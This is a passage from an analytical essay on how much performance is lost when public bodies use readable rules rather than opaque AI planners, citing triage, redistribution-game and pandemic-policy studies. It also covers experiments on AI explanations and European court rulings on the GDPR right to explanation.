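The cost of intelligibility is the performance of the best unrestricted rule minus that of the best readable one:

$$\text{cost} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} Q(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{read}}} Q(\pi)$$

Here *Q*(π) is again the average outcome under rule π, Π is the set of all possible rules, and Π<sub>read</sub> is the set of rules that people can read.

Suppose that out of every 100 people housed, 70 still have a home after a year under the office's old points system, 78 under the best short tree, and 80 under the best planner of any kind. Choosing the intelligible tree over the best planner then means that two fewer people in 100 still have a home. A study that compared the tree only with the old system would find a gain of eight, which is worth knowing but doesn't measure that loss. A study that compared the best planner only with the old system would find a gain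 of ten, and readots might wrongly conclude that simple rules keep ten fewer people in 100 housed.

Requiring a rule to be readable can't raise the best possible performance, because every readable rule is also available without that requirement. A readable rule can still win in a measured comparison, since nobody knows the best rule of either kind and researchers have to compare the best they can find. If a short decision tree beats a neural network, the network's designers probably had too little data or trained it badly. An easy win for the network may mean that nobody put much work into the tree. A fair comparison uses the same objective, the same data and similar tuning effort for both, then tests them on new cases.

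Both rules should also have access to the same facts. If a council lets the network use age but forbids the tree from using it, the gap will include the performance lost by ignoring age, and the council might want both rules to ignore it.

### Ventilator triage

Grand-Clément and colleagues made this kind of comparison with tree-shaped rules they had learned for rationing ventilators. They used records of 807 Covid-19 patients on ventilators at three hospitals in the Bronx, New York, in spring 2020. These hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so the researchers simulated a shortage.

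The study compared a decision tree and an unrestricted rule with New York State's official 2015 guidelines and with first come, first served. All but first come, first served use the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. Doctors check it when a patient first needs a ventilator and again after 48 and 120 hours. The tree is very simple. In a shortage, it excludes patients who score 11 or more at the first check, or 10 or more at a later one.

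The table gives the results for 180 ventilators. In the real data, with no shortage, 543 of the patients died.

| Rule | Average deaths | Deaths above 543 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York State guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Short tree | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Unrestricted rule | 568.5 | 25.5 |

Measured deaths are 5.6 higher with the tree than with the unrestricted rule, or about 1% of the total. The difference looks larger relative to the possible improvement over the state guidelines. Compared with those guidelines, the unrestricted rule prevents 14.4 deaths and the tree prevents 8.8, about 61% as many. Both comparisons are accurate, but people who want the difference to seem small will prefer the 1% figure.

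The measured performance loss could be too high or too low. The algorithm that builds the trees can miss the best one, which would overstate the loss. The unrestricted rule is the best for a simplified model of one patient at a time, but a better rule for a whole hospital may exist, in which case the measurement would understate the loss.

The simulation also assumes that doctors apply every rule correctly. In a real shortage, they would probably make more mistakes with the complex rule. If those mistakes cancelled more than about two-fifths of that rule's advantage over the state guidelines, a correctly applied tree would save more lives.

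Trees that used age as well as the SOFA score led to more deaths than trees that used the score alone, and adding other illnesses and personal details made little difference. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that using more information divides patients into smaller groups, which makes the estimates for each group less accurate. The result is relevant to the debate over whether triage should consider age, because there was no sign in these data that leaving it out increased deaths.

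### A redistribution rule that fits on a graph

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a planner to divide money in a way that people would vote for (*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). Their investment game has four players and ten rounds. Each round, every player receives coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the planner divides it among the players. One player gets ten coins a round, and the other three get the same number as each other, between two and ten.

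If the planner always divided the fund equally, a player who put in one coin would get back only 0.4 of a coin. Everyone would then have a reason to keep their own coins and take a share of what others contributed.

The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a planner to win these simulated players' votes. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the planner and ten under a rival scheme, and voted on which one to use in a bonus game.

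| Rival scheme | How it divides the fund | Votes for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 513 of 776 (66.2%) |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each player put in | 450 of 740 (60.8%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their own coins each player put in | 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) |

The planner's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian scheme, except that it pays almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. Its lead over that scheme disappeared when the coins were divided most unequally, where it won 47.4% of the votes, which was not reliably different from a tie.

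The researchers deliberately gave the planner no memory. It receives only the current round's coins and contributions, so it can't punish a player for being selfish three rounds earlier. This let them draw the rule as a surface showing how much of the fund the richest player gets for each combination of contributions. But the drawing averages the contributions of the other three players, so those players can't use it to work out their exact shares.

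These votes don't measure how much performance a planner loses by being intelligible, because none of the rivals was a similar planner with a memory. The closest was a group of 61 people who were trained for about an hour to divide the fund and paid £2 for every vote they won. These human referees could remember how players had behaved, and 62.4% of players still preferred the planner, according to the published version of the study, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. But the referees differed from the planner in much more than memory, so this result doesn't show that memory is useless.

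The researchers also trained another planner without memory on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. The original planner, which had trained on imitations of real people, won 57.2% of the votes against it. Two equally simple rules can therefore perform quite differently if one was trained on a worse model of how people behave.

### A simple rule based on a complex planner

A later DeepMind study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), came much closer to measuring how much performance a planner loses by being intelligible. Four players shared a pool that started with 200 units. In each round, a planner offered each player part of the pool. Players kept as much of their offer as they liked and returned the rest, which grew by 40%. The pool couldn't rise above 200 or recover from zero. This planner had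 a memory, and its objective was to maximize the total amount players kept over 40 rounds.

Simple schemes did badly. When players got equal shares, they usually kept too much and the pool ran out. The alternative, proportional sharing, based each player's share on what they had returned in the previous round, so anyone who returned nothing got nothing and could not rejoin. The pool lasted all 40 rounds in 60% of these games, but never with all four players still taking part. Under the learned planner, players kept about 150% more than under proportional sharing, and the money was spread more evenly.

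The researchers then studied the planner to find out why it worked. When they gave it false information that the pool was nearly empty, it favoured the players who had returned the most. When they told it that the pool was large, it shared more equally. It also tended to exclude players who had returned nothing for only one to five rounds before making them a generous offer. From these findings, the researchers wrote a readable rule, which offers player *i*

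$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

where *R* is the size of the pool, *c<sub>i</sub>* is what player *i* returned in the previous round, and *w* is the weight on equal sharing. They chose the exponent, 22, by testing many values on simulated players. The table shows what the rule would offer two different players.

| Size of pool | Weight on equal sharing | Offer to a player who returned nothing | Offer to a player who returned half the total |
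|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 | 79.6 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 | 85.6 |
| 160 | 0.7% | 0.3 | 79.7 |

While the pool is low, nearly everything goes to the players who return the most, which helps the pool refill. Once it is almost full, everyone gets enough to start taking part again. Players don't need to understand the exponent to follow this.

Koster and colleagues first compared the planner and the readable rule with 40 groups of players each. They found no significant difference between the totals, though 40 groups may be too few to detect a small one. They then trained a new planner using more games and larger networks, and tested it with 80 groups. The new planner produced a significantly higher total than the readable rule, although they describe the difference as slight. The readable rule spread the money more equally in both comparisons.

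Intelligibility therefore seems to reduce performance slightly in this game. The second comparison may exaggerate the loss, because the researchers retrained the planner but left the exponent in the readable rule at 22. They also tried only one family of formulas, and a different one might have done better. The gap might also change as players gain experience. The new planner's total rose over three consecutive games, but the researchers compared it only with proportional sharing.

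How much performance is lost by using the readable rule also depends on what people want to maximise. The planner's objective ignored equality. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, simulated planners with an added penalty for inequality. It found that a stronger penalty made the distribution of money more equal but reduced the total. A council that cared about both equality and the total would have to train the planner for both before comparing it with the readable rule.

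The earlier version also mentions a planner without memory that did nearly as well as the one with memory. This suggests that the planner in the investment game may not have lost much by lacking memory, but the two games are different.

Players in the common-pool game rated the planner or the readable rule on a five-point scale rather than voting. Those who had played under the readable rule rated it fairer and easier to understand than the other players rated the planner, and were more willing to play under it again. But they had also been told how the rule worked, while the other players were told only that the planner aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The ratings may reflect the better description or the more equal payments. An office with an opaque planner would also have trouble explaining how it worked, although these researchers could have told players about the temporary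 exclusions they had discovered.

The study also suggests a different use for complex planners. A housing office could train one on past records, study what it does well, and adopt only a readable rule based on those findings. The public could then debate the rule without understanding the planner.

### Gains that are not costs

In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used decision trees to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to job programmes. A tree fitted only to improve results might send all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses, if those helped each group most. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the data so that the facts the tree used no longer depended on characteristics such as sex. They fitted the tree to the adjusted data, then translated its cut-offs back into the original values so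 that people could still read it.

Making the tree fair reduced average employment chances only slightly. Bearth and colleagues describe the losses from both fairness and interpretability as relatively small in this setting. But their comparison of a fair tree with an ordinary one measures only the loss from fairness, since people can read both trees.

They also found that fairness helped some people and hurt others, mostly among those with weaker ties to the labour market. A small average loss in performance can hide these changes.

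Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, learned rules for managing the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States. They used the AI Economist, a framework that trains a simulated government and the simulated actors who respond to it. Here, the federal government set payments to citizens, and the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each chose one of ten levels of restrictions. The probability that state *i* chooses level *j* is proportional to

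$$\exp\Big(\sum_k o_k W_{kj} + b_{ij}\Big)$$

where each *o<sub>k</sub>* is a fact such as the number of infections, *W<sub>kj</sub>* is the weight that fact gives to level *j*, and *b<sub>ij</sub>* is the state's general leaning towards that level. Trott and colleagues call such rules log-linear.

In the simulation, national welfare, a weighted combination of deaths and economic output, was 4.7% higher under these rules than under the policies governments actually used. The learned rules imposed stricter limits at first and relaxed them sooner, which led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Like the gain of eight in the housing example, the 4.7% is a gain over past policy, so it doesn't show how much better a less readable planner would have done.

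Reading the weights helped the researchers find a possible flaw. The rules relaxed restrictions partly because time had passed, regardless of how the pandemic was going, and Trott and colleagues suggest that a designer might want to remove this. But log-linear rules are harder to read than a short decision tree. These rules have 510 state leanings alone, so hardly anyone could work out a state's restrictions by hand.

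### When the cost should be small

A readable rule should perform nearly as well as a complex planner when only a few facts help to predict the outcome, because a short rule can include most of them. The ventilator tree used one score, and adding more facts did not improve it.

Noisy outcomes also tend to reduce the performance lost by using an intelligible planner. An office with 500 records can't reliably learn that one kind of applicant gains two percentage points more than another, so a tree that ignores such differences may be worse than a perfect planner, but not much worse than any planner the office could build.

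As the records accumulate, a complex planner can start to learn these differences, and the gap may widen. This may be why the planner in the common-pool game outperformed the readable rule only after the researchers had trained it on more data, although the larger networks could also explain the improvement. Either way, an office that chose a readable rule because it performed just as well should repeat the comparison every few years.

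### When the cost should be large

Small errors can do more harm in long sequences of decisions. Suppose a readable rule picks the right action 98% of the time. If each decision affects a different person, about 2% of people get the wrong help. But if one mistake ruins everything that follows, as a wrong push can in Sokoban, the chance of getting through ten decisions without a mistake is 82%, and through 50 it is 36%. Chess has a similar structure, and nobody has written a short rule that plays anywhere near as well as Leela.

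Intelligibility can also reduce performance a lot when decisions interact. Suppose one of the two flats is next to a hospital. A would gain 0.42 from this flat and 0.40 from the other. B, who needs regular treatment, would gain 0.40 from the flat by the hospital and only 0.10 from the other. If applicants choose in order of arrival and A comes first, A takes the flat by the hospital and the total gain is 0.52. Swapping the flats would raise it to 0.80.

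A readable rule could fix this by reserving the flat for people who need regular treatment. But with 20 different flats and 200 applicants, the office might need dozens of such exceptions, and the rule would no longer be short. The ventilator and common-pool studies are weak evidence about problems like this because the ventilator tree uses one score and the common-pool planner receives only nine numbers in each round.

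The office could limit the loss in performance by keeping only the most disputed decision readable. A short rule could decide who gets a flat, and a complex planner could then decide which flat each person gets. This would still reduce performance whenever the best choice of people depended on the flats available. But C could check the refusal, and a mistake by the planner would leave someone with a less suitable flat rather than without one.

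### From games and simulations to government

The DeepMind games are good tests of how real people respond to a rule, but the people and the setting were unusual. The players were online volunteers from Britain and the United States who earned a few pounds for playing in groups of four. They couldn't appeal, campaign for a different rule or elect someone to change it. People who depend on a housing office for years might learn to exploit a rule that worked well in a half-hour game. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* presents its method as a way to design possible policies, not as support for letting AI govern.

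Simulations can include a whole country but have to assume how people will behave. The AI Economist's model explained only 35% of the variation in Covid-19 deaths in the 2021 data used to test it. It also left out infections that crossed state borders and used data from later in 2020 to design rules that started in March. Trott and colleagues say they don't endorse using the rules for real decisions.

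A simulation can also exaggerate how much worse an intelligible rule performs. A flexible planner can learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation that a short rule is too simple to exploit, so some of its advantage may disappear in the real world. Koster and colleagues reduced this risk by testing both kinds of rule on new people, but a similar test with ventilators would be unethical.

A housing office could safely compare the two kinds of rule by using each in randomly chosen months. If 78% of people keep their homes under the tree and 80% under the planner, the office would need results for about 6,500 people under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An office that houses 500 people a year would take 26 years to collect them. Until then, it couldn't honestly tell C that the opaque planner was worth having because it worked better. But in a country that houses 100,000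 people a year, the same difference would mean that 2,000 more people keep their homes each year under the planner, so a national government would have good reason to pool results from many offices.

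## Whether people understand and use the explanations they get

Until results like these exist, many offices will keep an opaque planner and explain its decisions to people like C. Even an accurate explanation is useful only if people understand it and can act on it.

Researchers have run many experiments on whether people understand and use explanations, but they have measured different things. One is comprehension, which means C can tell what the planner relied on and predict how it would treat a different file. Another is whether decisions improve, so that an official who reads the explanation approves more of the right recommendations and overrules more of the wrong ones. A third is trust, which means C believes the process was sound, and a fourth is successful challenge, which means C gets a wrong refusal corrected. An explanation can achieve one of these without the others. For example,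 a friendly letter might make C trust the office more without helping C understand the planner, and C might trust the planner less after understanding it perfectly.

### What 107 experiments measured

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 experiments on how people respond to explanations from AI systems. Most took place online, and many used mock-ups instead of working AI so the researchers could control how accurate the advice was.

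| What researchers measured | How they usually measured it | What explanations changed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the AI | Questionnaires, sometimes tests | Usually improved it, but could fail if people didn't know the subject |
| Trust | Questionnaires | Often raised it, but sometimes had no effect or lowered it, especially when the AI was not very accurate |
| Acceptance of advice | How often people followed it | Raised it in most experiments |
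| Intention to use the AI | Questionnaires | No significant effect in most experiments |
| Detection of errors | How often people rejected wrong advice | Mixed results from a few experiments |
| Performance | Mainly the share of correct decisions | Mixed results from a small share of the experiments |

None of these measures covers whether someone affected by a decision got it overturned. The evidence is strongest on what people think of a system and weakest on whether they can correct it, which matters more for oversight. Most work on explainable AI also relies on researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, as Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) note in *Explanation User Interfaces*.

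Experimental evidence on contrastive explanations, which suit planners well, is also scarce, according to Reinhard and colleagues. It is therefore hard to say whether C would understand a letter comparing a total of 0.82 with one of 0.80.

People who understand a model may still miss its mistakes. Reinhard and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that too much information can stop people from spotting a model's errors even when they can predict what it will do. This also applied to models whose workings people could see, so it is a problem for Rudin as well as for defenders of post-hoc explanations. A caseworker who can apply a short rule correctly may not notice when it gives a bad answer.

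### Officials who review recommendations

An explanation can help an official see that a recommendation rests on a bad reason, but it can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which this may have happened. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice but no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that some explanations could make people's decisions less accurate.

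Some studies in the 2026 review found that explanations made people worse at detecting errors but improved their overall performance. An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a planner makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. Suppose also that rejecting a wrong recommendation always corrects it and that rejecting a right one is always a mistake.

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
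|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 81 |

With explanations, the official makes seven more correct decisions but catches half as many wrong recommendations. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 80 correct decisions, so the official's review now adds only one. An audit of the reviewers should therefore report how many wrong recommendations they catch, as well as how many of their decisions are right.

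Explanations can reduce deference. Reinhard and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which counterfactual explanations made both experts and laypeople less likely to rely too heavily on AI. Other experiments found that people relied on AI too much when they had no explanation. The effect seems to depend on the kind of explanation, how much information it contains and what the reader already knows, so an office would have to test its explanations on its own staff.

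Daish and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, a chart warning of ethnic bias in the AI. They asked 48 people with no special expertise to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus the chart. Male and female candidates had the same criminal histories, as did black and white candidates, so differences in those histories couldn't account for unequal treatment.

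Participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the charts than when they decided alone. The improvement over recommendations without charts was marginal. Participants agreed with the AI 58.85% of the time without the charts and 56.61% with them, a difference that was not significant.

The researchers produced the bias figures in the charts with a random number generator rather than from a real model, so participants can't have become fairer by learning true facts about the AI. The charts may just have reminded them to think about bias, and a housing office could give that reminder without explaining its planner. The study is also weak evidence about how professionals would behave, because it had only 48 participants and none were parole officials.

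### Trust after losing in court

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports the results of a study by researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

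| Average answer | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The intention to appeal fell by 0.80 or 0.93 points, about 13% or 16% of the scale's range. The release doesn't report how widely the answers varied, which researchers need to compare effects between studies. If the standard deviation was 1.5 points, for example, the falls would be about 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually call medium-sized. With an explanation, the average answer still favored appealing.

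In the study, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This suggests that explanations increased trust mainly because the court had taken the trouble to give them, and less because participants had judged its reasoning sound. Participants only imagined losing their cases, and someone who had just lost a home or custody of a child might be much harder to reassure.

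### Which appeals disappear

A fall in appeals is good if the people who give up would have lost anyway, since they avoid months of worry and the tribunal has more time for everyone else, but not if people with good cases give up too. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* gives two reasons to protect people's ability to contest decisions: it helps correct errors, and it respects their dignity. The second reason applies even to people who would lose.

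The Dublin results don't show which appeals would disappear, because they don't compare correct rulings with mistaken ones. Suppose a housing office refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a tribunal always decides appeals correctly. The table compares sending no explanation, sending one that helps people judge their own cases, and sending one that only reassures them.

| Explanation | Appeals against wrong refusals | Appeals against right refusals | Total appeals | Appeals that succeed |
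|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 270 | 300 | 10% |
| Informative | 50 | 90 | 140 | 36% |
| Merely reassuring | 14 | 126 | 140 | 10% |

Both explanations cut appeals by more than half, but the informative one leads to 20 more corrected errors than before and the reassuring one to 16 fewer. To tell which kind it is sending, an office should look at how many appeals succeed as well as how many people appeal. It should also recheck a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged. With the reassuring letters, 86 of the 860 unchallenged refusals would be wrong.

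Refusal letters can make good appeals easier. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies could use AI to replace standard refusal letters with individual ones, at much lower cost than having staff write them. Each letter would describe the evidence needed for an appeal. This could help C if a payslip were missing from the file.

### Giving reasons or exposing the process

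de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, argue that governments are more likely to win public acceptance by giving reasons for their decisions than by exposing the whole process. Full transparency would mean publishing the deliberations about goals, the programmers' discussions, the training data, the source code and records of how officials used the system. Giving reasons means justifying the main choices and saying who is responsible for them.

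In a sketch from the British comedy show *Little Britain*, an official types in a claimant's details and announces, "Computer says no." If she then turned the screen around to show an inscrutable algorithm, she would reveal more of the process, but the claimant would still have no reason to accept the answer.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how much giving reasons affects the perceived fairness of a decision. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters refusing an asylum seeker's request to move to another centre, a mother's application for daycare and a student's application for a master's course. The letters gave different reasons, and each was either signed by an official or stated that the decision was fully automated. The table shows how much each reason raised the average fairness rating on a seven-point scale, compared with giving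 no reason.

| Reason given in the letter | Official's decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The office followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria and why this application failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Participants rated officials' decisions as fairer overall. The gap was about half a point when the letter gave no reason or only a general one, and about 0.2 points when it gave an individual reason.

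These results support the idea that reasons matter, but Henning and Langenbach didn't compare reasons with full disclosure of the process. The Dublin researchers came slightly closer. They found that explaining how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as explaining how it reached its recommendation. But a short description of a system is very different from its source code, so the comparison the theory depends on remains largely untested.

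The German results should also worry anyone who uses fairness ratings to choose explanations. Saying that the office followed the regulations raised the ratings, though it tells an applicant almost nothing. In the daycare letter, even the best-rated reason was only that the centres the mother had chosen had no places available. It raised the letter's rating by about 1.5 points, but she couldn't tell from it how the city had allocated the places or why other children had come first. The housing office could likewise truthfully tell C that no flat was available and leave out everything C needed to know about B.

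### Perceived and actual legitimacy

These experiments measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people believe a procedure deserves their acceptance. Lazar and Vredenburgh ask whether it actually does. Perceived legitimacy still matters because a government whose decisions people reject has to rely more on coercion, which de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht describe as costly, inefficient and morally problematic.

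But people's perceptions of a decision can improve while the decision stays the same. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 people encountered policy decisions they disagreed with. An interactive display showed people's personal experiences of the issues, collected by an AI interviewer, alongside predicted support for each policy. Using the display raised perceived legitimacy, trust and understanding of other people's views. That understanding is valuable in itself, though it doesn't improve the decision.

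*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people need to know why a system exists and is designed as it is, as well as how it produced their result. People can then judge whether their own outcome and the system as a whole are acceptable, and choose where to complain. For example, C might appeal against a wrong figure in the file, but would do better to write to a councillor about the decision to maximise predicted gain.

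To test whether its explanations give people this ability, an office could show volunteers a mix of correct decisions and ones with deliberate mistakes. A good explanation should make people trust the correct decisions more and the mistaken ones less. If it raises trust in both equally, it reassures people without helping them spot mistakes.

### When accuracy and interpretability conflict

The public may care less about explanations if getting them makes decisions less accurate. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about this in seven studies, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. When the researchers asked only about explainability, people thought it very important for parole decisions and much less important for organising photos. In an experiment with five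 uses of AI, including allocating vaccines, high stakes and scarcity each led people to value explainability more.

The researchers then asked people to use a slider to choose between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, people leaned towards accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They leaned further towards it when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explainability more. These answers are compatible, since people with more to lose can reasonably want more of both.

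Stakes and scarcity had little influence on this choice, however. Among 1,344 people representative of the US population, high stakes shifted the average answer by 0.06 standard deviations and scarcity by 0.03. In another experiment, where participants weren't told that stakes and scarcity could vary, scarcity had no significant effect.

Few offices face a choice as extreme as the one on the slider. In the earlier housing example, a readable tree kept 78 people in 100 housed and the best planner kept 80. Someone who would never accept an AI that was "not at all accurate" might or might not accept two fewer people housed in exchange for a rule that everyone could check, and the slider doesn't measure that preference. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have made accuracy more attractive by defining it as making fewer mistakes.

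*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* reports that British citizens' juries in 2021 favoured accuracy over explainability in healthcare, but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy in other areas. Jurors thought explanations could help people improve their prospects and help staff find and correct biases. The same public might therefore accept an opaque score for allocating donor livers but not for allocating housing.

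Surveys of the general public can also misrepresent the people who depend on a service. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports that welfare claimants were more averse to AI than other people were, regardless of how the AI traded speed against accuracy. A housing office should therefore report applicants' answers separately, or answers from the much larger number of people who will never need a flat could outweigh theirs.

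It should also ask about realistic choices. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) presents a survey that does this for hiring. Job seekers choose between pairs of systems that differ in features such as whether a human decides, whether applicants get an explanation, and whether the system wrongly rejects about 10% or 30% of qualified people. Varying the features at random makes it possible to estimate how much each one affects people's choices. A housing office could use the same method to ask applicants whether they would accept two fewer successful tenancies in every 100 in exchange for a rule they could read.

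## What legal rights to explanation have secured

People's rights to an explanation of an automated decision depend on statutes and how judges interpret them. In Europe, the law seldom bars public bodies from using opaque planners. More often, it requires them to tell people that software made a decision, explain the decision intelligibly, and provide for human review. People have won several cases on these grounds, though some waited more than five years for a court to decide what their explanation had to include.

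### When the right applies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. A council that let a planning system allocate flats with no human review would normally need such a law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

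Scholars long disagreed about whether that phrase created a right to an explanation or something much weaker. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in its preamble. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (Biltgen, 2024) considers whether the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) requires anyone to explain the black box, and warns that opaque technologies require increasing "blind trust" from both their users and the people they affect.

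In December 2023, the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score predicting whether someone will repay credit, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score (Noguera, *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*). Without this ruling, the agency, SCHUFA, could have said that it had refused nobody, and the lender could have said that it didn't know how the score worked. A company that runs a planner for a council might face the same duty to explain if the council simply follows the planner's results.

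### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The CJEU settled much of the argument about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling.

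The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. A Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need to make sense of it. The expert listed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

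The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism behind an automated decision and its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The complexity of its system doesn't excuse it from this duty. The judges derived the right from its purpose of letting people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons.

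The CJEU held that handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, calls this a good method.

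The words "actually applied" may matter most in practice. If the agency's real profile of CK differed from the one it had sent her, it had to explain the difference. An organisation therefore can't satisfy the law by clearly explaining a calculation it didn't use.

The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a trade secret or other people's personal data must show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting access may see.

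This is especially useful for planning systems, where the reason for C's refusal lies partly in B's file. Under the judgment, a regulator or judge could examine B's figures and decide how much to tell C. But C would have to trust the regulator or judge, because the CJEU did not give people a general right to the material needed to test an explanation themselves.

### What happened next in Austria

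Two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the credit industry's trade association about its consequences. In May 2025, the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment in another person's case. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a credit agency had denied making automated decisions. The proceedings revealed that the agency had sent companies scores for the complainant, although it had earlier claimed to have none. The court rejected the agency's claim to trade secrecy because the agency had neither said exactly what was secret nor submitted the material for review. It gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

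The man had filed his complaint in December 2018, nearly six and a half years earlier. Someone who wants a company to stop misusing their data might tolerate such a delay, but C would have lost the flat long before then.

In September 2025, noyb (2025), a campaign group that had brought another case, reported a more drastic ruling. The credit agency KSV1870 had scored a man automatically, and an energy supplier had then automatically refused him a contract. The regulator found the scoring unlawful, ordered an explanation, and banned KSV1870 from scoring him this way again without his consent. But according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, it accepted the supplier's automated refusal as necessary for a contract and reprimanded the company only for its lack of transparency. The decision was not final, and noyb expected an appeal.

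The ban was imposed because KSV1870 had no contract with the man, no consent from him and no law authorising what it did. How hard the score was to interpret did not matter, so even a points system simple enough to work out on paper would have been unlawful.

Austria's highest administrative court has since narrowed the right. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) considered the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had ruled that he was entitled to an explanation because such scores were generally decisive for the agency's customers. The higher court overturned this ruling, holding that the right required an actual automated decision that significantly affected him, not just the possibility of one.

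In Germany, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court ruling, makes it easier to prove that a score largely determined a company's decision. If the company paid for the score, judges presume that it did unless somebody shows otherwise.

C has a refusal letter and could easily prove that there was a decision. Someone on a waiting list would find this harder if a planner passed them over every month without issuing a refusal. The office could avoid this problem by treating each allocation as a decision about everyone considered for it, and telling them so.

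On the same day, the Austrian court also limited people's access to a score's inputs. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that the judges did not regard general economic statistics in a score as personal data in themselves, and overturned an order to hand them over. On this reasoning, C could see what the office recorded about C, but might have no right to see the local rent figures that the model combined with it.

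### Courts on rides and teaching posts

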